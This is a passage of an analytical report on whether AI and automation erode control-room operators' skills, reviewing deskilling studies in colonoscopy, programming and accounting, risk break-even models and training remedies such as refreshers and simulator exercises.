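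One operator who balances supply and demand said that the crew could not repeat every 15 minutes what it now did by hand, so everything would have to be automated. If a crew needed 20 minutes to arrange the reserves for one trading period by telephone, it would have 40 minutes to spare with hourly periods but would fall another five minutes behind in each 15-minute period. Practice would not remove this limit, because the crew would lack capacity rather than skill, as with the flight plans at NATS.

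These answers are evidence of risks, but not of how common those risks are. Svensson could not calculate a response rate because the companies keep the number of their operators confidential. Even if the 15 respondents had been a random sample, the share of all Nordic operators who are optimistic could plausibly range from a third to more than four-fifths.

Nobody appears to have measured skill decay in grid operators over the long term. The surveys record opinions, and the blackout investigations show how crews performed on one day without comparing that with their earlier performance. A grid company could start to measure the decay in its training simulator by switching off the alarms or the state estimator without warning in one exercise each year. It would need to record how long each crew took to notice and how much of the work it could then do by hand.

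## Does AI assistance weaken unaided skill?

Autopilots, valve controllers and line protection mostly took over actions. Operators still had to work out why a plant was malfunctioning, so they kept practising diagnosis while losing practice at control. AI can take over diagnosis as well. Sánchez (2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*) describes a randomised trial in which the language model GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written medical cases, while doctors without it scored 74%. If a control room assistant became that good at diagnosing faults, operators would have little reason to diagnose them before consulting it.

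This is why Macnamara and colleagues expect AI to erode skills more than autopilots have. If they are right, experienced operators could get worse at diagnosis, the skill they most need in a takeover, and new operators might never become good at it. There is little evidence from control rooms on either possibility, so we have to rely on evidence from other kinds of work, mainly medicine, programming and accounting.

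### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the clinics introduced it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to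 10.5 percentage points, so the loss could be anywhere from small to very large.

Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but included more men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. A change in workload is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the later period. Busier doctors may have searched more quickly, but the researchers had no record of how long each search lasted.

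The examinations with AI also cast doubt on whether AI weakened the doctors' unaided skill. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, a lower rate than without AI in the earlier period, although AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average across 20 randomised trials. Either the doctors had become less careful even with AI on, or something else, such as the mix of patients, had lowered detection throughout the clinics.

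*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that genuine skill loss is hard to reconcile with the secondary outcomes, because neither adenomas per examination nor advanced adenomas declined significantly. The first point is weak. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate. This measure varies more from patient to patient, so the fall was not statistically significant. Advanced adenomas did hold steady, at about 0.06 per examination, but these are often larger and easier to see, so the doctors may have missed mainly small growths.

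Even if AI caused the fall in detection, skill decay is a doubtful explanation, because the doctors still performed hundreds of examinations without AI. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months of partial disuse should have weakened their skill only slightly. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, suggest that doctors shift their effort from spotting growths to other parts of the examination. Either change could reduce detection without weakening the underlying skill, and more practice would not necessarily reverse it.

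### Two studies that found no loss

The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because the national registry records these without waiting for laboratory results.

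*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed doctors at one hospital in Japan for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, so the doctors worked both with and without it throughout.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | 53 |
| Examinations analysed | 1,443 | 5,013 | 4,712 |
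| Timing of the later unaided examinations | While doctors used AI on other days | After the AI's removal | While doctors used AI in other rooms |
| Change in unaided detection | From 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9% to 36.3% | Improved among doctors who had detected most, unchanged among the others |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant after adjusting for differences between patients. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall of about five points, so a moderate loss remains possible.

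Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. A temporary effect would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. But the Japanese doctors' unaided detection did not fall, even though they were still using AI. Their three years of experience may have hidden a loss, and natural improvement might have hidden one among the inexperienced Norwegians. *Reply to Henry and East*, a letter defending the Japanese study, accepts that studies of deskilling differ too much in method to support definite conclusions.

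Doctors also differ in how much they rely on the AI. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors for *When AI Meets Expertise*. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert, while most late-career doctors had stopped using the system because its false alarms distracted them. Ignoring an aid is unlikely to weaken a doctor's skill, which may partly explain the Norwegian result, since the experienced doctors there found no more polyps with AI than without it.

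All three studies measured how well doctors notice something on a screen, not how well they work out a cause. Even a firm result from colonoscopy would therefore only partly test the hypothesis.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Programming is closer to diagnosis, because a programmer has to work out why code fails. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

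The engineers who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how the library behaves. Engineers with AI finished only about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

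The engineers in this experiment started without knowledge of the library, and those with AI learned less of it. This is reduced learning rather than *skill decay*, because nobody lost a skill they already had.

Whether operators have lost a skill or never learned it affects how a company should respond to a weak crew. Suppose two operators each diagnose half of the faults correctly in a test without AI. One scored 90% before the company introduced its AI assistant, and the other joined afterwards and has always used it. After two days of practice, the first might recover to 85%, because people relearn a faded skill quickly. The second might reach only 55% and need months of training. The company cannot tell them apart from a single test score, but it can from earlier scores or the speed of retraining.

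Companies can easily miss the second problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of everyday AI use show people applying skills they already have, but reveal little about whether they are forming new ones. An operations manager would see quick, correct fault diagnoses in both operators' logs.

The Norwegian colonoscopy study gives some evidence against a general failure to learn with AI. Its inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and after it was removed they did no worse than before they had used it. However, all of them had performed at least 100 examinations before the study, so they had acquired the basic skill without AI. Three of the seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

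### Losses that nobody notices

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose software had for years handled the accounting of fixed assets such as buildings and machines. Employees discovered only after the firm stopped using the software that they could no longer do this work properly themselves, although they were still responsible for it.

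The researchers describe a self-reinforcing process. Employees relied on the software because it worked, so they paid less attention to what it was doing, to maintaining their own knowledge and to checking the results. As they understood less, they had to rely on it more. Neither they nor their managers recognised the decline while the software was running.

This case study covers one firm and has no test scores from before the software arrived. It shows that a whole workplace can lose the ability to do a task, but not how quickly or how often this happens. It also can't show how much of the loss came from employees forgetting and how much from newer employees never having learned. The software was conventional automation rather than AI that learns from data, so a workplace can lose a skill this way without using AI.

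Macnamara and colleagues argue that AI makes such a loss especially hard to notice. People who give up a task know they are out of practice, but a surgeon with an AI assistant still operates every week with good results. The surgeon therefore has no obvious reason to suspect that they have become worse at the judgements the assistant now supplies. Learners may have the same problem, because a correct explanation from an assistant can make them feel they understand more than they do.

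Macnamara and colleagues offer no measurements of their own to support this argument. To test it, researchers would have to ask people to predict how they would score without AI, then compare the predictions with their actual scores. The accounting firm's experience fits the argument. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* also reports an editorial's warning that AI could act as a crutch for trainees and hide gaps in their skill until somebody takes it away. But the argument applies only to people who never work without the AI, and a regular test without it would show them how well they perform unaided.

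### AI as a teacher

The same assistant could also improve skills. It could explain why it suspects a clogged filter, answer questions at night when no instructor is available, and turn recent faults into practice exercises. Earlier tools did less harm than people feared. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which students who used calculators improved in arithmetic and problem solving. However, students using a calculator still decide what to calculate, while an AI assistant may make that decision too.

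Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that the effect of AI on learning depends heavily on how people use it. Engineers who handed the coding or debugging to the assistant generally scored below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked it for explanations, or only asked about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65% or more, about as well as the group without AI. These subgroups had between two and seven members, who chose their own approach. More curious engineers may have asked better questions and learned more, so asking for explanations may not have caused the higher scores.

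Practice on generated exercises could matter more for operators. In the earlier model of retention, an operator left with 1.2 faults a year kept 48% of the training gain on average. Suppose the AI replays in a simulator each of the 10.8 faults it handled, and withholds its diagnosis until the operator has given one. If each replay restored half of the lost skill, average retention would be about 84%. The operator would get most of the benefit of handling those faults, and the plant would not have to wait for a human response.

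These exercises would cover routine faults, which the AI can already handle. A rare crisis is by definition beyond the AI, and a crisis scenario it generates may get the physics wrong. The Three Mile Island crew had learned a dangerous rule from a simulator that could not reproduce their accident. Engineers would therefore have to check generated scenarios against a reliable model of the plant.

There is also little evidence that assistants teach well when their main purpose is to get work done. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find that people perform better with AI, but afterwards perform the same or worse without it. It adds that the result depends heavily on how people interact with the AI. Operators responding to an alarm will usually want the AI to give them the answer rather than teach them how to find it.

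### Operators who have to pass a test

Licensed operators differ from most of the people in these studies because they must show in training and examinations that they can do the job. This requirement should protect them best against failing to learn a skill in the first place. An engineer in Shen and Tamkin's experiment could finish the task without understanding the library, but a trainee operator could not easily hide such a gap in an examination without AI.

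Competitive programming offers a rough parallel. Yao (2026, *When the Scaffold Stays On*) followed 10,419 users of an online practice site where nobody enforces limits on AI, and linked them to the entrants of supervised contests that prohibit it. The patterns were consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI to supplement their practice and excluding those who used it to replace practice. Such a test selects people who already have the skill but does not train those who fail, and a grid company short of operators cannot turn many of them away.

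The accounting firm's experience also applies to any task that the licence examination leaves out. Controllers at NATS, for example, might pass every test of directing aircraft and still be slow at entering flight plans by hand. It applies too if examiners leave the AI on, because they would then be testing the operator and the software together. A control room crew might have only minutes to relearn a task, while accountants could take weeks.

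The skill loss suggested by the Polish result, if it is real, would be the hardest kind for a licensing system to catch. Those doctors were fully trained, and the researchers measured them during ordinary work rather than in an examination, where people concentrate because they know they are being watched. An operator could therefore diagnose every fault correctly in the yearly simulator test but look less carefully on a quiet night shift, after getting used to an assistant that usually detects the problem first.

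## When does automating routine faults raise the total risk?

Automation can still be worthwhile if it weakens operators' skills, because the AI may prevent more failures than the operators add. The effect on total risk depends on how many routine failures the AI prevents, how much more often operators fail on the faults left to them, and how much worse those failures are than routine ones.

### The break-even point

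In this invented example, a plant has 100 faults a year, of which 95 are routine and 5 are hard ones that the AI cannot handle. (Real crises are far rarer, but five a year keeps the arithmetic simple.) Operators who do everything by hand fail on 2% of the routine faults and 10% of the hard ones. The AI fails on 0.2% of the routine faults and leaves the hard ones to the operators. After some years with the AI, operators are out of practice and fail on a share p of the hard faults.

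If every failure costs 1 unit, the yearly costs are:

By hand: 95 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.10 = 2.4

With AI: 95 × 0.002 + 5p = 0.19 + 5p

The two are equal when p is 2.21 ÷ 5, or 0.442. Automation therefore lowers the total risk until operators fail on 44% of hard faults, more than four times as often as before.

But a mishandled crisis usually does far more damage than a mishandled routine fault. If it does 50 units of damage, the total is 1.9 + 25 = 26.9 units when operators work by hand and 0.19 + 250p with AI, where p is their failure rate in crises. The break-even point drops to 10.7%, so a rise of less than one percentage point in that rate would cancel the benefit of AI.

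For any cost C of a hard failure, the limit is

p = 0.10 + 1.71 ÷ (5 × C)

where 1.71 is the number of routine failures the AI avoids each year. The frequency of hard faults and their cost matter only through their product. One hard fault a decade that costs 2,500 units gives the same limit as five a year that cost 50. The permitted rise is also the same whatever the starting rate, so operators who already failed on 30% of hard faults could go only to 30.7%.

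AI may also prevent some hard faults, for example by repairing small faults before they combine. If it prevents two of the five, the remaining three add 150p to the total risk, and the limit rises to 17.8%.

| Cost of a failed hard fault | Limit with five hard faults | Limit if AI prevents two of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.2% | 73.7% |
| 10 | 13.4% | 22.4% |
| 50 | 10.7% | 17.8% |
| 1,000 | 10.03% | 16.7% |

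When crises do far more harm than routine failures, routine failures add little to the total risk, and automation reduces that risk mainly by preventing crises. However, the AI will probably prevent the easier ones. Suppose two in every five crises are easier, and operators used to fail on 4% of those and 14% of the rest, an average of 10%. If the AI prevents the easier ones, operators will fail on 14% of the crises that remain, even with no loss of skill. Skill decay can then add only 3.8 points before the plant reaches the 17.8% limit.

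### Automating some of the faults

A company can also automate only part of the routine work. The earlier model of retention, in which each fault restores an operator's skill and the skill then fades, shows why this might be better than automating all of it. Suppose eight crews share the plant's faults, so each would handle about 12 routine faults a year by hand. Suppose a crew's failure rate on hard faults rises in a straight line as retention falls, from 10% with full manual practice to 50% with no skill left. Each failure again counts as a loss of 1 unit.

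| Share of routine faults that AI handles | Failure rate on hard faults | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.40 |
| Half | 14% | 1.72 |
| Three-quarters | 19% | 1.57 |
| Nine-tenths | 29% | 1.79 |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 46% | 2.52 |

The total cost is lowest when the AI handles about three-quarters of the routine faults. Each further fault it takes over saves the same amount as the one before, but the practice operators lose is more valuable. Near full automation, the total cost is higher than with no AI. If a hard failure costs 50 units, automating even half the routine faults raises the total cost from 26.9 to 34.8.

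These results assume that handling routine faults keeps operators ready for hard ones. If it doesn't, automating routine faults won't make operators less ready, and the company should automate every routine fault that the AI handles better than people do.

### The missing measurements

A company can count its routine faults and check how often the AI fails on them. Nobody appears to have measured how much operators' failure rate on hard faults rises after years of automation, or how much of that rise routine practice would prevent. There is also no good estimate of how many hard faults AI prevents in a control room.

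Even the starting rate of 10% is usually a convention. According to the British regulator HSE, engineers typically assume a one-in-ten chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action when needed. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits a basic alarm and the operator's response to it with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2011) calls measuring the human error rate at a site "troublesome" and says this is one reason some companies don't count operators as a layer of protection.

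Hard faults are too rare in real plants to settle the question. To estimate a 10% failure rate with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, a plant would need about 1,800 hard faults, which would take more than 350 years at five a year. Simulators can supply more cases, but only of crises that someone has anticipated.

Accident rates show the combined effect of automation and everything else that has changed. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives ten-year averages of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights for third-generation jets, which introduced electronic displays and navigation computers, and 0.04 for the fourth generation, whose computers also keep the aircraft within safe limits. Airbus has an interest in this result, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It also credits training, regulation and safety culture,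 and it leaves out the crash of a fourth-generation Boeing 787 that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet established the cause. The difference is still large enough that the newer automation probably did not raise the total risk of flying. But both generations have autopilots, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of automating routine work.

### Why a better tool can leave a weaker crew

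A company that knew all these quantities might still choose to let skills decline. Gan and Gan model an organisation in which staff and an automated checker both look for a particular kind of error, as an operator and a diagnostic program might both look for a clogged filter. The organisation pays for practice and training, bears the full cost of missed errors, and knows that unused skills fade. It keeps the amount of skill that minimises its expected cost.

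In the model, evidence from people and from the checker adds up. If K is the skill that staff have gained through training and practice, and G is the checker's contribution, the chance of detecting an error is

Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the value in brackets. The 0.25 is what people contribute without special training, and the 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5%.

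Extra skill improves detection less when the checker already provides plenty of evidence. For staff with a skill of 0.48, one more unit of skill raises detection from 53% to 64% with a weak checker (G = 2.25), but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with a strong one (G = 16). The organisation therefore has little reason to pay for more skill while the strong checker works. If the checker failed, the same unit would raise detection from 21% to 37%, but in the example the checker is down only a fifth of the time.

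| Checker | Skill kept | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures are for a failure after a long period of normal service. By then, the organisation with the strong checker has stopped all routine practice and kept only a little training. The organisation starts to rebuild skill as soon as the checker fails, so the gap later narrows.

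Over a long period, the organisation with the strong checker still misses fewer errors overall, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. During failures, however, it misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. If neither organisation changed how much skill it kept, an error missed during a failure would have to do about 2.7 times as much harm as one missed at other times for the weak checker to be the better choice. The ratio could easily be higher than that in a control room, because the unusual conditions that cause an AI to fail may also be the ones that endanger the plant.

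An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the medium checker, an organisation that pays for 30% of the damage detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that pays for all of it. A grid company that pays only a fraction of the cost of a blackout would have a similar incentive to maintain less skill.

A regulator could instead require a minimum level of unaided detection. In the example, a minimum of 50% adds about 15% to the organisation's cost with the strong checker and nothing with the other two. The regulator would not need to know how often the checker fails, which is hard to estimate for a rare event.

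The parameters are all illustrative, so the percentages are not forecasts for any real organisation. The result also requires that people and the checker can substitute for each other, whereas a tool whose output needs expert interpretation could make skill more valuable. The model covers only failures that staff recognise at once, unlike the stalled alarms in Ohio.

### Training that starts too late

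A company might plan to let skills fade and retrain its staff if the AI fails. Gan and Gan show with simple arithmetic what this plan leaves out. Suppose the work requires a skill level of 1, staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. Staff who start at exactly 1 fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 before the training helps. To still have 1 in the last of those periods, they must start with

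1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

The company therefore needs 37% more skill than the task requires. This reserve grows quickly as training takes longer to work. If training took 12 periods, as it might for new grid operators who train for almost a year, staff would need to start at a skill level of about 3.2. Training already under way reduces this requirement, as does any practice staff get from working manually during the failure.

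The calculation fits a long outage, such as one caused by a cyberattack that disables an AI system for months. An emergency that lasts an hour leaves no time for skills to fade further or for retraining, so the crew has to rely on the skill it has when the alarm sounds.

### When skill is only a fallback

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about better AI. It separates the AI's capability (how well it performs when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). In the paper, a firm decides how much work to give an employee who is less skilled than the AI. Involving the employee lowers output now but builds their skill for later.

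In the single-firm version of Singh and colleagues' model, greater future AI reliability reduces the firm's investment in skill, but greater future AI capability has no effect. This is because the employee's future skill matters only when the AI has failed, and the AI's earlier capability is then irrelevant. In Gan and Gan's model, people also contribute while the checker works, so a more accurate checker makes them less valuable. Gan and Gan's model better describes an operator who reviews an AI's diagnoses, while Singh and colleagues' model is closer to automation that runs the process alone until it stops.

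A more reliable AI also makes skill harder to maintain, because employees practise when the AI fails. They need to take part in more of the work to keep their skill, while the firm wants to pay for less practice. With the learning and forgetting rates that Singh and colleagues use in one illustration, an employee must take part in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% if it fails only 5% of the time.

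Competition for staff can change this. If employees can move, they may prefer a firm that builds their skills, and firms can then respond to a more capable AI by involving people more. But trained employees can also leave. In one example, two identical firms adopt opposite policies, and the one that builds no skill earns more per worker (7.732 against 7.465). Airlines can hire each other's pilots, so both effects could matter there. A grid company is often the only such employer in its region, so the single-firm version is more relevant to it.

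Neither model has been fitted to data from operators, but both show that a company can reduce its reserve of skill just by comparing costs, without being careless.

### Alternatives to human takeover

Some processes can manage a hard fault without a skilled operator.

| Process | Automatic safe shutdown | Independent backup system | AI that handles crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor that cools itself | Yes | Mainly for monitoring | Little need |
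| Older reactor | Only if cooling continues afterwards | Yes, for cooling and instruments | Hard to prove safe |
| Chemical plant | For many units | Yes | Where engineers can simulate the process well |
| Aircraft in flight | No | Yes | For well-defined dangers, such as a stall |
| Power grid | No, though it can disconnect some customers | Yes, for the control software | For events too fast for people |

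Automatic shutdown is the best choice where stopping is safe, but it sometimes stops the plant unnecessarily. A person can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown (Process Improvement Institute, 2017). *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a method for choosing between a human and an automatic response that weighs the missed failures and false alarms of both.

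In the invented plant, suppose operators now fail on 20% of the five hard faults each year and each failure causes a loss of 50 units, for an average loss of 50 units a year. A shutdown system that fails on 1% of these faults would reduce this to 2.5 units. If each shutdown loses 1 unit of production, the five necessary ones bring the total to 7.5 units, and the total would stay below 50 with up to 42 unnecessary shutdowns a year. An operator who prevents a few needless shutdowns but misses real emergencies at this rate therefore leaves the plant with a higher total loss than the shutdown system would.

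An independent backup system suits processes that have to keep running. It can be much simpler than the main system, for example by holding an aircraft level without planning its route. But it protects against a failure only if the same cause doesn't disable both systems. Two systems that each fail 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, fail together 0.01% of the time. If one in ten failures has a cause that affects both, they fail together about 0.11% of the time, roughly eleven times as often. The backup at NATS stopped because it received the same flight plan that had stopped the main system.

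Operators may not be independent either. Slides by HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) call demonstrating operators' independence "problematic" and raise the case of an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor. If a false reading from that sensor has misled the automation, it will probably mislead the operator too.

Automation can also take over some crises. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*, the protection that keeps fourth-generation jets within safe limits has helped to cut fatal accidents from loss of control by 91% compared with the third generation. Fourth-generation jets had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025. This is strong evidence for automating the response to a well-defined danger, although the system follows rules written by engineers rather than learning from data. It also leaves people with the cases it cannot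 handle. The Air France crew had to fly without the protection after the loss of speed readings switched it off.

An AI would have to learn from simulations how to handle a crisis that nobody has seen before. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the collapse in Spain and Portugal the first of its kind in Europe, so records of earlier European blackouts would not have included an example.

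Even an imperfect automatic response could have helped in the final 90 seconds, when people were too slow to help, if it did not cause trouble on normal days. During the half hour of swings beforehand, an AI would have had to outperform a practised crew, including in conditions missing from its simulations.

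## What keeps operators ready, and how well does it work?

A company can replace the practice that automation removes, or it can design the automation so that a takeover demands less of the crew. Most of the experiments are about the first approach, and most of their participants were students running a simulated plant.

### Refresher training

A refresher is a short session that restores a skill people have learned but not used since. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) compared three kinds. They taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant, a procedure of at least 13 steps with a limit of three or four minutes. A week later, three-quarters of the students had a refresher lasting about half an hour. A week after that, all the students tried to start the plant without help.

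The practice group started the plant four times and could consult the manual. The skill-test group had one attempt, after reading that a town's water supply depended on it. The symbolic rehearsal group did exercises about the procedure, such as putting its steps in order, without running the plant.

A third of the students learned a fixed sequence of steps. Another third learned a sequence whose last steps depended on a temperature, and the rest had to carry out two sequences at once. The table shows their mistakes at the final test as a share of all possible mistakes.

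| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Steps depend on a temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Skill test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Right after training, the groups made 11% to 27% of the possible mistakes, so even the practice group had usually lost some skill since then. Across the three tasks, students who had a refresher did better than those who didn't, and those who practiced did better than those who took the skill test. But the practice group had four attempts and a manual, so the experiment does not show that one practice run helps more than one test.

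On the temperature-dependent task, the symbolic rehearsal group remembered the steps but did not complete the start-up in time. They made the same share of mistakes as the skill-test group but produced less than 1 litre of purified gas on average, compared with 160. *Counteracting skill decay* (2014) reports a similar result from two earlier experiments with 68 people each. Running the plant preserved the skill, while rehearsal and written questions preserved knowledge but allowed moderate skill decay.

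A refresher matters most for the first attempt. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019), 76 students started the same plant five times in a row, two weeks after training. On the first attempt, students who had practised during those two weeks produced about 267 litres of gas, compared with about 138 litres for those who had not. From the third attempt on, after at most six minutes of running the plant, the groups no longer differed reliably.

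Evidence from industry is more limited. In *What should I do now?*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) tested a virtual-reality refresher on 24 trainee chemical technicians, who then made fewer errors and responded faster in emergency scenarios. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 studies, also concluded that small refreshers slow the decay of complex skills.

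Refresher training takes only half an hour, so companies have little reason to wait for better evidence before using it. The experiments don't show how often to hold it, because Frank and Kluge's participants were beginners who went only weeks without practice. Refreshers also suit only procedures that someone has already written.

### Simulator exercises

Simulators let a crew practise diagnosis and decisions as well as procedures. Kluge (2016), in *Cognitive Readiness*, distinguishes physical fidelity (how closely a simulator resembles the control room) from psychological fidelity (how far it calls for the same thinking). A full-scope simulator has little psychological fidelity if the instructor names the fault beforehand. An exercise with printed trend charts might have more, at least for diagnosis. The simulator's model of the process also has to be accurate, and the one used to train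 the Three Mile Island crew was not.

Realistic training also includes pressure. In the 2019 experiment, half of the students gave a mock job interview and did mental arithmetic in front of an unresponsive panel before they started the plant. The stress did not measurably reduce their gas production, but it did affect a side task, which was to record the level of one tank three times during the start-up. The average fell from 3.0 recordings to 2.4 among students who had had the refresher, and from 2.1 to 1.6 among the others. The refresher improved monitoring but did not make it resistant to stress. Instructors can add telephone calls and impatient managers to an exercise so that the crew practises watching the rest of the plant while dealing with one fault.

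The timing of sessions matters as well as their content. Suppose a company gives each operator 16 hours of simulator time a year, each session fully restores the skill, and the skill then fades at the earlier model's rate, losing half the training gain in 6.5 months.

| Schedule | Average share of the gain kept | Share left just before the next session |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours once a year | 56% | 28% |
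| 8 hours every six months | 74% | 53% |
| 4 hours every three months | 86% | 73% |
| 80 minutes every month | 95% | 90% |

The last column matters most, because a crisis may come the day before the next session. The table overstates the benefit of very short sessions, since 80 minutes may not be enough to restore a complex skill. Still, it suggests that a company with one long course a year could gain a good deal by splitting it, without paying for more simulator hours. Extra sessions mainly require more staff time. Four more training days a year take up just under 2% of an operator's roughly 220 working days.

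Scheduled exercises also remove one task of a takeover, noticing that something is wrong. In a 2013 experiment, Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall, some in the form they knew from training and some unexpectedly. The pilots handled the familiar versions well and consistently, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely.

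Instructors should therefore hide some failures in sessions with another stated purpose. They should also run some sessions in which nothing fails, because a crew that meets a fault every time will spend the session looking for one. The faults should come in new combinations, so that a memorised response sometimes fails, though even good exercises cover only crises that somebody has foreseen. Kluge recommends discussing each exercise afterwards to draw general rules from it and correct misunderstandings, and giving teamwork training to whole crews rather than individuals.

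### Practice on the live process

Operators can also practise by switching off working automation for a while. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and training. According to Gan and Gan, the agency cited an increase in manual handling errors and warned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce flying skills. Later that year, a working group from government and industry recommended that pilots get opportunities to practise.

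Three years after the advice, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a report by the US transport department's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who use automation stay proficient in manual flight. The FAA was also not well placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so it was unclear how much practice the advice had produced. The FAA estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flight time, which would leave 12 minutes of manual flying on a two-hour flight. Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016) reports that the inspector general's auditors interviewed managers at nine of 81 airlines, so their picture of airline practice was limited.

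Hand-flying is realistic and needs no simulator, but pilots cannot practice every skill that way. Airliners usually cruise between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where they are separated vertically by only 1,000 feet and pilots normally have to leave automatic altitude control on. The Air France copilots therefore could not have learned on ordinary flights how an A330 handles at 35,000 feet. Pilots need a simulator for that practice. Since 2019, US airlines have had to provide simulator training in manual flight with unreliable airspeed.

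In an experiment Kluge describes, one group learned the start-up procedure and then returned to the simulated plant for regular sessions of routine operation that never required a start-up. She concluded that normal operation alone does not keep people ready. Live practice probably preserves the skills it exercises and few others. A grid company that wants operators to manage without the state estimator needs to let them work without it for a time, and more hours of supervising the normal system are a poor substitute.

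Manual periods add risk because people make more mistakes than good automation. In the invented plant from the previous section, operators fail on 2% of routine faults and the AI on 0.2%, so returning ten routine faults a year to operators adds an expected 0.18 failures a year. Suppose the plant also has five hard faults a year. If failing on a hard fault does 50 times as much harm as failing on a routine one, manual periods make up for the added risk if they lower the failure rate on hard faults by about 0.07 percentage points. If all failures do equal harm, they have to lower it by 3.6 points. Live practice is therefore easiest to justify where failing on a hard fault does far more harm than failing on a routine one.

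The company can reduce the risk further by choosing quiet periods and leaving independent protection on. It can also have operators decide before they see the software's answer. At a grid control center, the operator at the load desk could work out the next set of instructions to generators, compare them with the program's, and send the better set. This takes a few minutes and adds almost no risk to the grid, but operators practise judgement more than action.

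Rotating tasks among operators is another inexpensive measure. An operator at a chemical plant, quoted in *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries*, said supervisors plan the staffing so that everyone does everything regularly. Rotation spreads practice more evenly but doesn't add to it, so if automation leaves 12 faults a year for six crews, each crew still handles only two.

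### What the rules count

Several industries have rules on operator practice that companies must follow. According to Gan and Gan, US rules require reactor operators and airline pilots to have done a minimum amount of recent work. NERC's standards for grid operators focus on training.

| Operators | Recent work | Training and tests |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor operators (10 CFR 55.53 and 55.59) | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter | An operating test every year, and yearly practice of specified abnormal events |
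| US airline pilots (14 CFR 121.439) | Three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days | Regular simulator training and checks under other rules |
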